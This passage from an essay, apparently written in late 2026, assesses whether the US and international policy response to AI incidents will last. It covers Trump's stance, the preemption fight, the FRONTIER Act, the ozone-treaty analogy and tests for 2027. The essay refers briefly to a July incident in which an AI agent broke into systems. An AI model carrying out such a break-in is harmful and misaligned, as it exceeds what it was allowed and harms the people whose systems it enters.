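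After Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". Common Dreams attributes his position partly to a belief that AI has kept the stock market high despite inflation, tariffs and the conflict with Iran. He had some reason to worry about the market, since Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in value within days in November when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump then pressed the board to take Huang back, and it did.

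A dispute over who should regulate AI has also delayed action. Technology companies want one national standard, while many state legislators refuse to give up laws that already work. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind the Utah bill, told a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to reintroduce the bill.

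### An early stage or a passing alarm

A hopeful reader can compare the autumn of 2026 with the spring of 1985, when governments signed the Vienna Convention on ozone, which contained no controls. Binding cuts followed thirty months later. The US-China dialogue also lacks controls and could gain them in the same way. Several detailed bills are ready for the next opportunity to legislate, which Kingdon calls a policy window, and the leading developers say they want rules that bind everyone.

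The comparison makes the present look better than it is, because the Vienna Convention was at least a written treaty and the United States wanted controls to follow, whereas the American president now opposes international rules. The timing is also worrying, since thirty months from the September summit would be March 2029, far beyond the 6 to 12 months that worry Dario Amodei.

Attention may instead fade. The American economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public interest in a problem tends to rise suddenly, then fall as people realise what they would have to give up to solve it, but that agencies created at the peak usually outlast the interest. The autumn left little that is likely to last in this way, since the dialogue has no rules and the accord has no penalties. The new House caucus on AI safety may prove more durable. It has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans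 to advise Congress quickly after incidents.

Attention had lasted into early December, five months after the attack, but some of it had shifted. Policymakers in Washington spent much of November on Huang and on who buys American chips. Leaders of both parties in the House want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, so the next binding federal law on AI may well restrict China's developers rather than America's.

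The new Congress will be a better test, because Democrats will hold 56 of 100 Senate seats and at least 259 of 435 House seats from January. They will still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and if Trump vetoes a bill, they will need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives to override him. Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and would require audits when AI helps to build new models. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and without Republican support the bill would be only symbolic.

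For the comparison with 1985 to hold, three things should happen by the end of 2027:

- Congress passes a law, with Trump's signature or over his veto, that lets an official stop a dangerous model even while it is still inside the company.
- The United States and China write down which incidents they must report to each other, and at least one of them reports one.
- A leading developer prolongs a pause for safety reasons while its rivals keep training.

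The law would be the most convincing of these signs, because it would show that the government was willing to give something up. If attention is fading, the bills will stall again over state powers, the dialogue will continue without producing a text, and the next breach as serious as July's will lead to fewer proposals than July's did. Opinion polls will not help much in judging whether attention is fading, since people can go on saying for years that AI is moving too fast while they vote on prices. A quiet 2027 would also be hard to interpret, since some loss of interest would be reasonable if no agent broke into anything that year.

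Even if the response to AI incidents is still at an early stage, it may not lead to an agreement like the Montreal Protocol. In 1988, a hopeful observer could have compared climate change to ozone depletion in the same way.
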